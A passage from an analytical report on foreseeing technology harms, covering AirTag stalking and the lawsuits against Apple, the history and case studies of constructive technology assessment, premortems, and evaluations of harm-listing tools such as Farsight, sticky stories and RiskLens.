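| iPhone user who lives apart from the stalker | Phone alert; sound after three days | Faster phone alert with directions to the tag; sound after 8 to 24 hours |
| Android user who lives apart from the stalker | Sound after three days | Automatic phone alert; sound after 8 to 24 hours |
| iPhone user who lives with the stalker | Phone alert; probably no sound | Phone alert, unless the stalker turns it off; occasional sound |
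| Android user who lives with the stalker | Almost none | Automatic phone alert; occasional sound |

Some stalkers get around these protections by removing the speaker, and sellers on eBay have offered tags that are already silent. In October 2026, the accessory company ElevationLab withdrew a product called the AirTag Silencer after heavy criticism. *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns* (Mendes, 2026) called it an "obvious fact" that stalkers might want one. The first news reports about AirTag stalking had appeared five years earlier.

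### How common is the misuse?

In a 2022 statement, Apple defended the AirTag by describing a customer who used one to recover a wallet lost on the subway and a parent who used one to find critical medicine their child had lost on a bus. Apple called misuse "rare" but gave no figures. It also said that police can trace a tag's owner through the serial number on every tag. That must deter some stalkers, but probably not a partner whom the victim could identify anyway but is too frightened to report.

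The news site Motherboard obtained 150 police reports mentioning AirTags from eight American police agencies. The reports covered eight months, according to Digital Trends. About a third came from women who had been notified that someone else's tag was tracking them, and most of those cases involved a current or former partner, according to *Apple AirTags* in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts.

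Eight agencies are too few to give a national figure, and the reports don't show how many tags people were using harmlessly. They also miss victims who never found the tag or who feared that going to the police would provoke their abuser. The alerts distort any comparison with other trackers, because a victim who gets a warning can report it, while a silent tracker from another company does not appear in police files. One reader of *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported* (Schneier, 2022), which passed on Motherboard's figures, asked how much tracking had been done with Tile, an older rival.

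Plaintiffs suing Apple allege a much larger number, saying that the company received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 37 a day. It is unclear what counts as a report. Apple has said that borrowed keys and a relative's forgotten AirPods can also set off alerts, so some reports may have been false alarms. No study seems to have measured whether the AirTag increased stalking overall or mostly replaced other trackers that give no warning.

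### Hughes v. Apple

Lauren Hughes, who alleges that a stalker hid an AirTag in the wheel well of her car, sued Apple in December 2022. The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) cites at least two reported murders in which the killer used an AirTag to track the victim. By 2024 the suit had 38 plaintiffs, who alleged that before and just after launch, advocates and technologists had urged Apple to rethink the product, and that Apple had ignored them.

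Apple argued that the people who misuse its products are to blame. It relied on an earlier case in which a California court refused to hold it responsible for crashes caused by drivers distracted by their iPhones. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the harm in the AirTag case was directly related to the product's stated purpose, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

In March 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed most of the claims but let three California plaintiffs continue suing for negligence and under strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took care. Judge Chhabria called it "a close question". He wrote that the AirTag's usefulness to stalkers had been obvious from the beginning, but did not decide whether Apple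 had done enough to prevent stalking. At that stage a court must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and he said Apple might ultimately win.

One of the three, Àine O'Neill, says her iPhone alerted her to an AirTag in November 2022, and she heard it make a sound somewhere under her car. She, her roommate and a garage could not find it. A second garage said it would have to strip the car, which she could not afford. Apple told her it could not disable the tag unless someone had it in hand, and the police said they could not fully help until she found it. O'Neill says the alerts continued for more than a month, and that she gave up an acting career in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland. If her account is accurate, Apple's system detected the stalking, but she still could not stop it.

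In November 2024 Judge Chhabria dismissed product liability claims from outside California, at least temporarily, according to Law360's *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*. Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of three nationwide classes of victims. Because state laws and the facts of each stalking differ, victims have to sue one by one, and by May more than 30 had done so.

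People were still suing Apple over AirTags in the autumn. In September an Oregon woman sued over a tag that she says her former boyfriend taped under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She claims she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). An October suit concerns alerts that someone turned off using the victim's iPhone passcode (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026). Partners, unlike strangers, often know a person's passcode. No ruling so far has decided whether Apple's safeguards were adequate.

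### A safeguard designed for the wrong attacker

Apple passes the first three of the four questions. Its announcement described unwanted tracking before the AirTag went on sale, so the evidence doesn't depend on memories that hindsight may have altered. Apple took the danger seriously enough to build alerts that its competitors lacked, which Fowler acknowledged even while criticising the alerts.

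Whether the change worked is disputed. The plaintiffs emphasize an internal Apple document saying that the safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent" misuse. Apple had said much the same in public, where it wrote of features that "discourage" tracking and Drance called them "deterrents", so the document is less damaging than it sounds. The timing of the alerts is a bigger problem. According to the plaintiffs, Apple now estimates that a phone alert takes four to eight hours, while the 2023 experiments suggest that a tag can reveal much of a person's day within one hour. So a stalker may well learn a victim's new address before the victim gets any warning.

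The alerts exposed many hidden tags, including those in about 50 of Motherboard's police reports. They were best suited to catching someone who slips a tag into a stranger's bag, because the stalker's phone is soon far from the tag. A partner who lives with the victim resets the alert timer every evening, may know the victim's passcode, and has an innocent explanation if the tag is found in a shared car. The prediction that someone would use AirTags to stalk people was accurate, but too vague for engineers to know which of these stalkers to design against.

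The NNEDV, which Apple already knew, could have warned Apple about stalking before launch. WIRED's op-ed *Apple's AirTags Are a Gift to Stalkers* urged Apple to give survivors and experts a central role in development from the start, which is the idea behind constructive technology assessment. Doing so would probably have helped Android users most. Apple could have released a scanning app on the first day instead of nearly eight months later, and it could have started with the shorter sound delay, since changing the delay took only a software update.

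Even with the best advice, Apple would have found it harder to deal with tags hidden by someone who lives with the victim. A tag that a husband hides in his wife's car sends the same signal as one on keys he left there by accident. If Apple sends alerts sooner, it will catch more stalkers, but it will also send more false alarms to families who share a car, and some of those families will turn the alerts off.

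## Constructive technology assessment in practice

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) calls for involving affected people early in design, which Apple seems not to have done with the AirTag. Researchers in the Netherlands developed CTA in the 1980s and have since tried it on subjects as different as medical chips and meat substitutes. In a few cases they also recorded what the participants did afterwards.

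### From early warning to early involvement

Technology assessment began in the United States at the end of the 1960s as a way to warn governments about the side effects of new technologies. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972 (Kuhlmann, *Constructive Technology Assessment*). Early assessors assumed they could predict how a technology would develop and what it would do to society. That became hard to believe in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998). Very few people had expected the oil crisis of 1973, and the oil shocks made many assessments worthless, including some that hardly anyone had thought were about energy. Narrow technical forecasts also failed, such as one that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres in car tyres.

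Even correct warnings tended to come too late to affect the design. In the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the historian Johan Schot blames a division of labour in which engineers invented things without having to think about the effects, and regulators later limited their use. He gives chimney filters and catalytic converters as examples of the unsatisfactory results. This somewhat undervalues the catalytic converter, which removes most of the carbon monoxide from a car's exhaust, although it does not reduce the fuel that the car burns.

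In 1984 a Dutch government memorandum called for technology assessment that would feed continuously into decisions, and in 1986 the government set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, describes what followed. NOTA recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its budget on studying impacts. Its PRISMA project persuaded several firms to consider the environment when designing their products and processes. The firms mostly chose small, easy changes and did not involve users or environmental groups. After an evaluation in 1992, NOTA turned to advising parliament and organising public debates, and was renamed the Rathenau Institute. University researchers did most of the later work on constructive technology assessment.

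### How a project runs

A CTA project usually has an organiser from outside the company or laboratory, often a social scientist. The organiser first maps the people and organisations with a stake in the technology, including its developers, funders, regulators, likely buyers and anyone it might harm. The organiser then visits and interviews them to learn what each expects and whom each is waiting for.

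The organiser uses this material to write scenarios, which are short accounts of how the technology might develop and how people might respond. One Dutch project on nanotechnology in food packaging started with producers and retailers unwilling to invest until they knew whether consumers would accept the packaging and how governments would regulate it. Its three scenarios explored different ways out of this deadlock. In the first, the technology found only a few minor uses. In the second, the prospect of strict regulation deterred small companies, while large companies welcomed the certainty and went ahead. In the third, a group of companies won support by inviting consumer organisations and risk researchers to join them.

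Next, developers and outsiders discuss the scenarios at a workshop. Developers tend to treat questions about their technology as obstacles, whereas outsiders, who can usually choose something else, want to compare the technology with the alternatives. The developers then apply what they have learned to the design, and the organiser repeats the exercise as the design changes. The process depends on developers attending. In 1995, residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic congestion and came up with several feasible systems, but the traffic engineers were not there, which Schot thought defeated the essential purpose of CTA.

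### Forcing, niches and meeting places

*The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) identifies three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

Technology forcing means setting a requirement that existing products cannot meet and leaving the industry to find a way. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions. The state withdrew the 1998 target in 1996, after the carmakers argued that batteries were not good enough. Schot thinks such a rule can work as CTA if it makes developers, users and regulators respond to one another, even if they never meet.

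Strategic niche management means trying out a technology in a protected setting, or niche, which Schot and Geels describe as a space where the technology, its users' habits and the rules about it can develop together. Dutch researchers helped create the approach, but the best-known electric vehicle trials they studied were outside the Netherlands, for example on the German island of Rügen and in the Swiss town of Mendrisio. In *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport*, Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues (2002) concluded that people often miss important lessons from such trials because the trials do not challenge basic assumptions about how people choose to travel. A trial that puts an electric motor in an ordinary car and counts the breakdowns will mainly teach its organisers about motors. Twitter's limited trial of the retweet button had a similar weakness.

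A locus for alignment is a meeting place where groups that usually work separately can adjust their plans to each other. Around 1990, a Dutch study of car recycling found that car designers and scrap processors had little contact and were working against each other. The designers wanted new materials to make cars lighter, but these materials made recycling harder. Van den Ende and colleagues report that getting the two groups to talk and adapting the design process contributed to a solution, though they do not say how much waste it prevented.

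### Medical chips and a vote on privacy

A lab-on-a-chip moves tiny amounts of fluid through channels on a chip, so that a doctor or patient can run a test without sending a sample to a laboratory. For the Utrecht University doctoral thesis *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, van Merkerk (2007) designed and evaluated a CTA project on the medical uses of these chips. The project ran from May 2005 to February 2006 as part of NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology research programme.

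The project collected 54 individual scenarios through interviews of one to two hours, in which people described what they expected the technology and its market to look like in 2010. Four workshops followed, two mainly with scientists and companies and two that also included people such as health professionals and insurers. In one workshop of each pair, participants presented scenarios and discussed them. In the other, they chose which issues to discuss.

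Thirteen people came to the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006. Each had three votes to distribute among ten issues drawn from the 54 scenarios. Of the 36 votes cast, 8 went to what the "real" market would be in 2010, 5 to whether self-testing was desirable, and none to privacy and the availability of genetic information. That afternoon the group discussed who would pay for the chips and why good applications were so little used. It also produced more than fifty ideas for applications in ten minutes and scored a selection of them for feasibility and desirability.

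The vote on privacy shows how a CTA exercise can pass the first of the four questions and fail the second. The privacy problem was on the list before most of the products existed, but this group gave it no weight. Most participants had professional reasons to care about markets and payment. No patients attended, so those who worked on the technology sometimes spoke for them.

Two months later, the project interviewed participants about what had changed:

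| Effect reported after two months | Participants |
|---|---|
| Changed their scenario, at least in details | 85% |
| Considered more people or aspects in their work | 75% |
| Changed their attitude to collaboration | About 50% |
| Took new action | Almost none |
| Thought differently about the longer term | Almost none |

Participants clearly learned something from the workshops. One health professional, who had found it almost impossible to reach the right person at an insurer by phone, was glad to talk to one there, and the insurer suggested working out the costs and benefits together. But by the time of the interviews, no scientist or company had started anything new with an outsider, and van Merkerk reports no change to the design of a chip. One scientist explained that projects were already running and changes would have to wait for new ones. More than a year later, Albert van den Berg,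 a professor whose group worked on the chips, said that a spin-off from his group was now working with a health insurer. Van Merkerk did not consider this a direct result of the workshops.

The percentages come from participants' own accounts of their thinking, and there was no comparison group of people who had not attended. Scientists and companies might have learned some of the same things anyway during a year of trying to sell medical devices. Van Merkerk also concluded that mixed groups choosing their own issues worked best, but there was only one workshop of each type, so the difference could easily be due to who attended.

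### Meat substitutes that people would eat

A project on meat substitutes came closer to changing a product. It was part of the Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993 and looked for ways to make production and consumption 10 to 50 times more environmentally efficient over 50 years. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, consumers and environmental groups met three times, with support from Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist Brocades, and agreed on minimum standards for new protein foods that could replace meat.

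The discussions showed that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, so they redirected some of their research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes. Schot calls this highly successful in one sense, but notes that the participants never discussed what people value in food and that nobody planned to continue CTA in the research that followed.

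The project therefore anticipated a real problem, that people might refuse to eat the product, and changed the research in response. Companies have an interest in hearing about that problem because it costs them sales. A company gains much less from hearing that its product will sell well and harm someone else, as the AirTag did. Success with meat substitutes is weak evidence that the same method would make a company act on a warning about misuse.

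### Nobody has checked the predictions

No published study seems to compare the harms raised in a CTA exercise with the harms that later occurred, so we don't know how many harms the method catches or how many false alarms it produces. The lab-on-a-chip project would be a good place to start, because its 54 scenarios described 2010 and anyone with access to them could now check them against what happened.

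One reason for the gap is that supporters of CTA judge it mainly by its process. Schot proposes three criteria: whether participants anticipate social effects throughout the design, whether they see that technical choices are also social choices, and whether they learn, including about their own assumptions. A project can meet all three and still fail to foresee the most serious harm. Robinson's *Constructive technology assessment* describes the aim as helping people reflect on their strategies while a technology emerges and spreads. That is even harder to check against later events.

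The usual defence of CTA is that it aims to broaden design, not to predict effects. Schot writes that there is "no presumption that all social effects are predictable". Because surprises are certain, developers should keep looking for effects after release and design things so that they can postpone or reverse decisions. The design of one waste disposal site, for instance, allowed later changes to reduce the risk, which gave engineers and local groups time to negotiate what "safe" meant. A scenario can also be useful without coming true, if it leads someone to prevent the outcome it describes.

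This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a forecast, but supporters also claim that CTA gives better results. In his encyclopedia entry, Schot says that it will lead to fewer undesired effects because design will respond better to what people want and affected people will learn to negotiate with developers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement of CTA's effects. Schot has also wavered on whether broadening is an end in itself. He accepts that it is in the 2001 article, but in the encyclopedia entry he says that it is not and that "broader" need not mean "better".

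### Nordmann's case against speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that responsible design requires knowledge of the future. In his discussion paper *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he points out that firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers for a child running into the road after a ball. They don't need to know whether either will happen. They prepare because similar things have happened before. Even relevant knowledge can fail to help. When physics students had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it hit a certain spot, many let go directly above the spot and the ball carried on past it, although they all knew about inertia.

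Nordmann accepts this kind of preparation, which concerns "the world as we know it", but criticizes attempts to foresee the effects of technologies that depend on breakthroughs nobody has made, such as machines that read minds. By the time such machines existed, people would have changed along with them and might think differently about privacy. We cannot know how, and Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge the technology on their behalf by our own values. Speculation can also distract people from what is already happening. Nordmann thinks fracking, an old idea, surprised technology assessors because they were watching for scientific breakthroughs.

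Nordmann would still let people imagine different worlds, as long as they treat each one as a proposal and ask whether they would want it, without first deciding how likely it is. David Guston, who defends attempts to anticipate the future, worries that an ethics confined to the present may help perpetuate present injustices. A practical objection is that a developer choosing between precautions needs some idea of how likely each harm is, as Croy argued against Collingridge.

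Nordmann's argument allows such estimates when they rest on experience, and most of the harms discussed so far arise in familiar circumstances. The developers of the retweet button and the AirTag, for instance, could have prepared by studying how people had misused earlier products. Estimates based on experience are harder to separate from speculation when the product is a chatbot that people treat as a friend. Some of its effects resemble those of older products, but others may depend on habits that people form only after years of use.

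Nordmann counts CTA among the methods that assess a technology while people are developing it, and considers the argument compatible with several of these methods. But the argument does suggest that the organiser of a workshop on a new feature should spend less time on imaginative scenarios and more on complaints about similar features.

### Who takes part, and who decides

Critics also ask whose concerns CTA brings in. Genus (2005) argued that it should rest more firmly on democratic principles and pay attention to how non-experts take part in the discussion. Laypeople who are invited may still lack the technical vocabulary or debating skill of engineers who discuss the subject every day. The lab-on-a-chip project had a mild version of this problem. One participant from outside both medicine and technology found the workshop useful but struggled to join in because the topics were so far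 from everyday work.

Inviting more kinds of people does not fully solve the problem. It is hard to hold a conversation in a large group, and in a small one each interest has only one or two representatives, whose personal opinions may not be typical. If an interest has only one representative and that person is ill on the day, nobody speaks for it.

The bigger question is who makes the decision. In most of the Sustainable Technology Programme, users and citizens took no part, partly because the managers needed ideas that would attract businesses, the only source of lasting funds. In 1996 the Dutch government began an open discussion about expanding Rotterdam's harbour, which Schot treats as CTA although it was not called that. Many senior officials and industry representatives did not take part and commented only after it had finished. Of the participants who answered a survey, 71% said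 that citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government decided to build the new harbour, but it also agreed to study some of the consequences in more detail and to look into moving polluting activities elsewhere. Schot believes it would not have agreed to this without the discussion.

Defenders can reply that CTA was designed to change technologies, so it makes sense to invite people who can change them. Schot admits that democracy was not a prominent goal, but expects CTA to make design more democratic anyway and regards democratic criteria as a useful addition. Delvenne and Parotte ask what kind of democracy assessors have in mind. The NNEDV could have spoken for abuse victims at Apple if interest groups are enough, but if individuals should take part themselves, Apple would have had to find willing survivors and make it safe for them to participate.

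In either case the company could still have ignored the advice, because CTA can bring a warning to a product's designers but doesn't give the person who raised it a vote on the launch.

### Nine months in a software company

There also seems to be no published case of a company taking a software interface or an AI feature through a full CTA project, and no documented adaptation of CTA to AI from 2025 or 2026 with results that can be evaluated. The well-documented projects concern physical technologies and infrastructure. Clarke reports that over fifty years technology assessment in general has narrowed its focus, involved the public very little and paid less attention to risks. Clarke proposes a broader kind of impact assessment for advanced technologies that would start earlier and that any organisation could carry out.

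The time an assessment takes is an obvious obstacle. The lab-on-a-chip project took nine months, not counting the follow-up interviews. Twitter released the retweet button about three months after announcing it, and an AI company can update a model several times in nine months. Nine months is easier to justify for hardware such as the AirTag, which a company cannot redesign once it has been sold.

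Much of that time went into research that a company could shorten. Each lab-on-a-chip participant spent no more than a day in total. Three interviewers doing two interviews a day could collect 54 scenarios in nine working days, and the workshop lasted an afternoon. A company that already knew whom to invite could probably finish one round in a month, though it would understand the people involved less deeply.

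Schot concedes in his encyclopedia entry that CTA will slow some projects down, but says that almost all small design changes can go ahead without negotiation. It is hard to tell in advance which software changes are small. The retweet button only saved users some copying and pasting, and the AirTag's three-day delay was a software setting. To avoid starting from nothing each time, a company could keep a standing panel of affected people and have it spend a few hours reviewing each new feature. The panel would have to see products before the public did, and its members would need to be free to criticise a company that was probably paying them.

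## Premortems and harm-listing tools in experiments

A premortem needs no outsiders and takes up only part of a meeting, so a company can adopt it far more easily than constructive technology assessment. Using software that suggests possible harms takes developers even less effort. Researchers have tested both in experiments, mostly by counting how many problems people come up with.

### How a premortem works

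The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in a short article for the Harvard Business Review, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). Once the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolite. The project manager reads out one reason, then the others take turns adding a new one until no new reasons are left. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

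A premortem assumes the project has failed, so a person who explains the failure well looks clever, whereas someone who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting is criticising their colleagues. Klein describes a project to supply military planners with new algorithms. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

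Take an invented AI feature called Where Was This?, which works out where someone took a photo. Five people attend the premortem, and each reads out one reason in the first round:

| Person | Why the feature failed | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | It confused similar beaches, and reviewers made fun of it | Show three guesses instead of one |
| First engineer | Each search cost more than it earned | Limit free searches |
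| Designer | A man found his former girlfriend's new flat from the view out of her window | Name only the city for photos taken in homes |
| Support agent | People asked us to block searches of their photos, and we had no way to do it | Build an opt-out before launch |
| Second engineer | It located indoor photos much better than we had told anyone | Measure this and tell the whole team |

The second engineer's reason resembles the one in Klein's story because somebody in the room already knew the important fact. A premortem is good at bringing out such facts, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. If none of the five has worked with stalking victims, they may not realise that a stalker could also have access to the victim's private photo library.

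How the leader describes the failure also matters. Klein's examples all concern projects that fail for the organisation running them, for instance because interest waned when the chief executive retired. The AirTag did not fail in this sense. A leader who wants the team to find misuse should probably ask it to imagine that the feature is popular and that people are using it to hurt others. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording produces better warnings.

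### The 30% claim

Klein supports the premortem with research that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Articles and training courses have repeated the figure since.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether people should treat it as certain or only possible. Treating the event as certain mattered more than whether it was past or future. People who did so gave about 30% more reasons, according to *The premortem*, a chapter of an online text on corporate decisions.

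The 30% is therefore an increase in the number of reasons people gave. Nobody rated how good the reasons were. To find out whether people had identified them *correctly*, the researchers would have had to compare them with the true causes. Someone who would normally list ten reasons might list thirteen in a premortem, and all three extra reasons could be wrong. The experiment also tested only one part of the premortem. It didn't test having people write their reasons alone and then read them aloud in turn, which may help as much or more.

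In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole technique. They had 178 students evaluate a university's plan for an epidemic of H1N1 flu. Some held a premortem, while others wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or used no particular method. Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident to begin with. Nobody carried out the plan, so there was no result to compare the students' confidence with. Unfortunately, one of the three experimenters had also invented the technique.

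*Improving Planning*, a thesis on premortems, used a more realistic setting than the flu study. In one experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. Unlike the flu study's participants, the cadets then carried out their own plans. But they knew within hours how an exercise had gone, and the outcome depended largely on them, whereas harmful uses of a new feature may take years to appear and usually come from strangers. None of these premortem experiments tested whether the method helps people predict misuse of a product.

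### Blip and Farsight

Several research groups have built software that supplies examples of harm to people who might not think of them. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built Blip, a collection of about 5,700 summaries of harmful effects of technology, drawn from online articles in WIRED, MIT Technology Review and elsewhere. Users can browse the summaries by technology or by the part of life affected. In a first study, nine computer science researchers listed harmful consequences from memory, by searching online and with Blip. On average, Blip gave them seven consequences they had not found by the other two means. In a second study, six researchers used Blip to look for consequences relevant to their own projects. Each found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

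A catalogue of thousands of harms should help people add to a list. The seven extra consequences show that people had not thought of everything, but they don't show whether those consequences were likely to happen.

Farsight, a tool developed at Google, works inside the software developers use to write prompts, the instructions given to a language model. It compares the prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and shows the most similar reports. It also uses a language model to list possible uses of the product, the people it might affect and the ways it might harm them, in a tree that the developer can edit. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

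Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Of the six without expertise in responsible AI, none usually considered potential harms while writing them. The main experiment had 42 participants, also from Google, and three stages:

1. Each person spent up to ten minutes alone listing possible harms of an AI email summarizer.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on a different product, a classifier for toxic text, with one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of 20 harm categories.
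3. They worked alone again for up to ten minutes, this time on an article summarizer.

Fourteen people used each aid. Between the first and third stages, the average number of harms people listed rose by 2.42 after Farsight and 3.00 after Farsight Lite, and fell by 0.14 after the guide. In a second comparison, 28 people used both the guide and one version of Farsight, on different products. They listed about four more harms with Farsight, but the Farsight count included the language model's suggestions they chose to keep. The first comparison is better evidence of learning, because people had no help in the third stage. But the third stage came straight after the second, so we don't know whether the effect lasts.

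Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, then judged how likely and how severe the 989 listed harms were. Each harm received scores from three raters, who did not know which aid the person who listed it had used. The average scores did not differ significantly between the aids, and Wang and colleagues concluded that people had found more harms of the same quality.

The ratings are too unreliable for that conclusion. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, one rater gave this the lowest possible score for likelihood and another gave it the highest. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference between the aids, in either direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge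 the low agreement and suggest that people from affected communities help with such ratings.

The recordings of people thinking aloud may be more useful than the counts. Before using an aid, most participants looked for ways the software could malfunction. Afterwards, more of them began by considering who would use it and for what, and both versions of Farsight did more than the guide to make people think about deliberate misuse. This change is valuable because features can do harm while working as their engineers intended, as the retweet button and the AirTag did.

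Farsight also produced some doubtful warnings. It sometimes suggested that scammers would use a maths-tutoring product to explain complex investment schemes to their victims, which some participants found relevant and others unrealistic. The tool offered no remedies, and several people said this left them anxious or overwhelmed. One participant warned that people have an "empathy quota", which a long list of harms might use up.

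### Stories for developers who see no problem

People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI (RAI) probably care about the subject already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach those who don't. They spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation whose governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching. The data scientists mostly ignored these. When the researchers asked one of them about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

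Nahar and colleagues responded with "sticky stories", short invented accounts of harm done by the developer's own product. In one, a company's maintenance software delays repairs to an elevator because few people use it. The only employee who needs that elevator is disabled, and one day it traps him for hours. A language model writes the stories in several steps, and other steps select and revise them to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant.

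The researchers recruited 29 participants with advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general. All of them analysed their own projects, first listing harms without any stories. They then did a second task with either two sticky stories or two ordinary stories of about the same length, which a language model had written from a single instruction.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
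|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

These are large differences for such a simple intervention. The sticky group started out faster on the first task, but the effect on time remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Participants spent part of the extra time on the stories themselves. One asked for three more stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. Time and the number of categories show that people engaged with the exercise, and Nahar and colleagues wanted to improve that engagement.

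Sticky stories have a weakness as an aid to prediction because likelihood is not one of the five qualities they are meant to have. A story may surprise a developer because the harm it describes is unlikely. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, rated 78% of a sample of sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of ordinary ones, but it rated a smaller share of them as relevant (89% against 98%). A team that relies on the most dramatic stories to identify harms may neglect less dramatic ones that are more likely.

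One sceptical participant, who worked on code generation, called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". The story still led the participant to concede a realistic risk, that the system could be biased against code written by people who don't work in English.

The study was also the only one of the tool studies to look for changes in people's work, so it provides the only evidence from these tools on the third of the four questions, whether a warning changed the design. Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group reported steps such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, adding safety filters and checking labels more strictly. None of the three from the ordinary group described a concrete change. The sample is tiny, the changes are self-reported, and people who had done something were probably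 more likely to reply.

### Asking students with ECHO

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, surveyed a much larger group of 251 university students. They wrote scenarios in which an AI system for medical diagnosis or hiring was biased in one of five ways, for example because its training data left out part of the population. For each scenario, they asked about harm to a particular party, such as a patient, a job applicant, the developer or the hospital. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a fixed list. ChatGPT answered the same questions.

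For patients, the top answer under every type of bias was damage to health and well-being, chosen by between 47% and 80%, though it tied with lost opportunities in one case. For job applicants, the top answer was usually a lost opportunity. The 251 students gave sensible answers, but a hospital would already know that a wrong diagnosis can damage a patient's health.

Tantalaki and colleagues then looked for harms that people had picked unusually often for one type of bias, and found 23 such links among 205 combinations. At their lenient threshold, about ten would be expected even if the type of bias made no difference. One of the 23 connects using a hiring system outside its intended purpose with "technology-facilitated violence" against applicants, which looks like a chance result. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

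ECHO had no comparison group, so it does not show that the procedure finds more harms than a developer would think of alone. Students also cannot report harms that are missing from the list. The summary tables mostly keep harms that about half the respondents chose, but the number of people who choose a harm is a poor guide to its importance. In the workshop on medical chips, for example, nobody voted to discuss privacy. ECHO also keeps a count of all the answers, and a reviewer looking for surprises should start with the rare ones.

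### Matching new products with old incidents

Farsight's users rated its incident reports lower than its other features, because many seemed irrelevant to their products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is meant to solve this by ranking past incidents by how much a team could learn from them about a new product. It uses GPT-4o to label products and incidents on eight attributes, including the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. An incident scores higher when more of its labels match the product's and when the two descriptions are similar. RiskLens learned the weight for each match from 50,000 pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance.

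For 50 new products, the researchers compared RiskLens's top five incidents with the top five from a simpler method that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens chose a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler method chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

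The phishing case is the better warning. But GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from, so the test partly measured how well RiskLens imitated GPT-4o. One author judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is fairly reassuring, though an outsider would have been a better choice.

Twenty-one people, mostly students and researchers, also tried RiskLens. Afterwards they rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 scales, but there was no comparison group. Sessions lasted at least an hour and a half, and many people would probably prefer their second plan after spending that long with any tool. In response to their comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and revised the instructions to the judge along the same lines. RiskLens then won 91.4% of comparisons,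 up from 86.2%, but the rise does not by itself show that the recommendations improved, because the judging had also changed.

Tang and colleagues took the version of RiskLens that had learned only from products and incidents up to October 2024 and applied it to 150 products from the following twenty months. It won 128 of the 150 comparisons (85.3%). These comparisons did not test whether RiskLens could foresee actual harm, because GPT-4o was again judging which incident seemed more relevant, and nobody checked whether any of the 150 products later caused harm.

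### What the experiments measured

| Method | What the researchers measured | Comparison |
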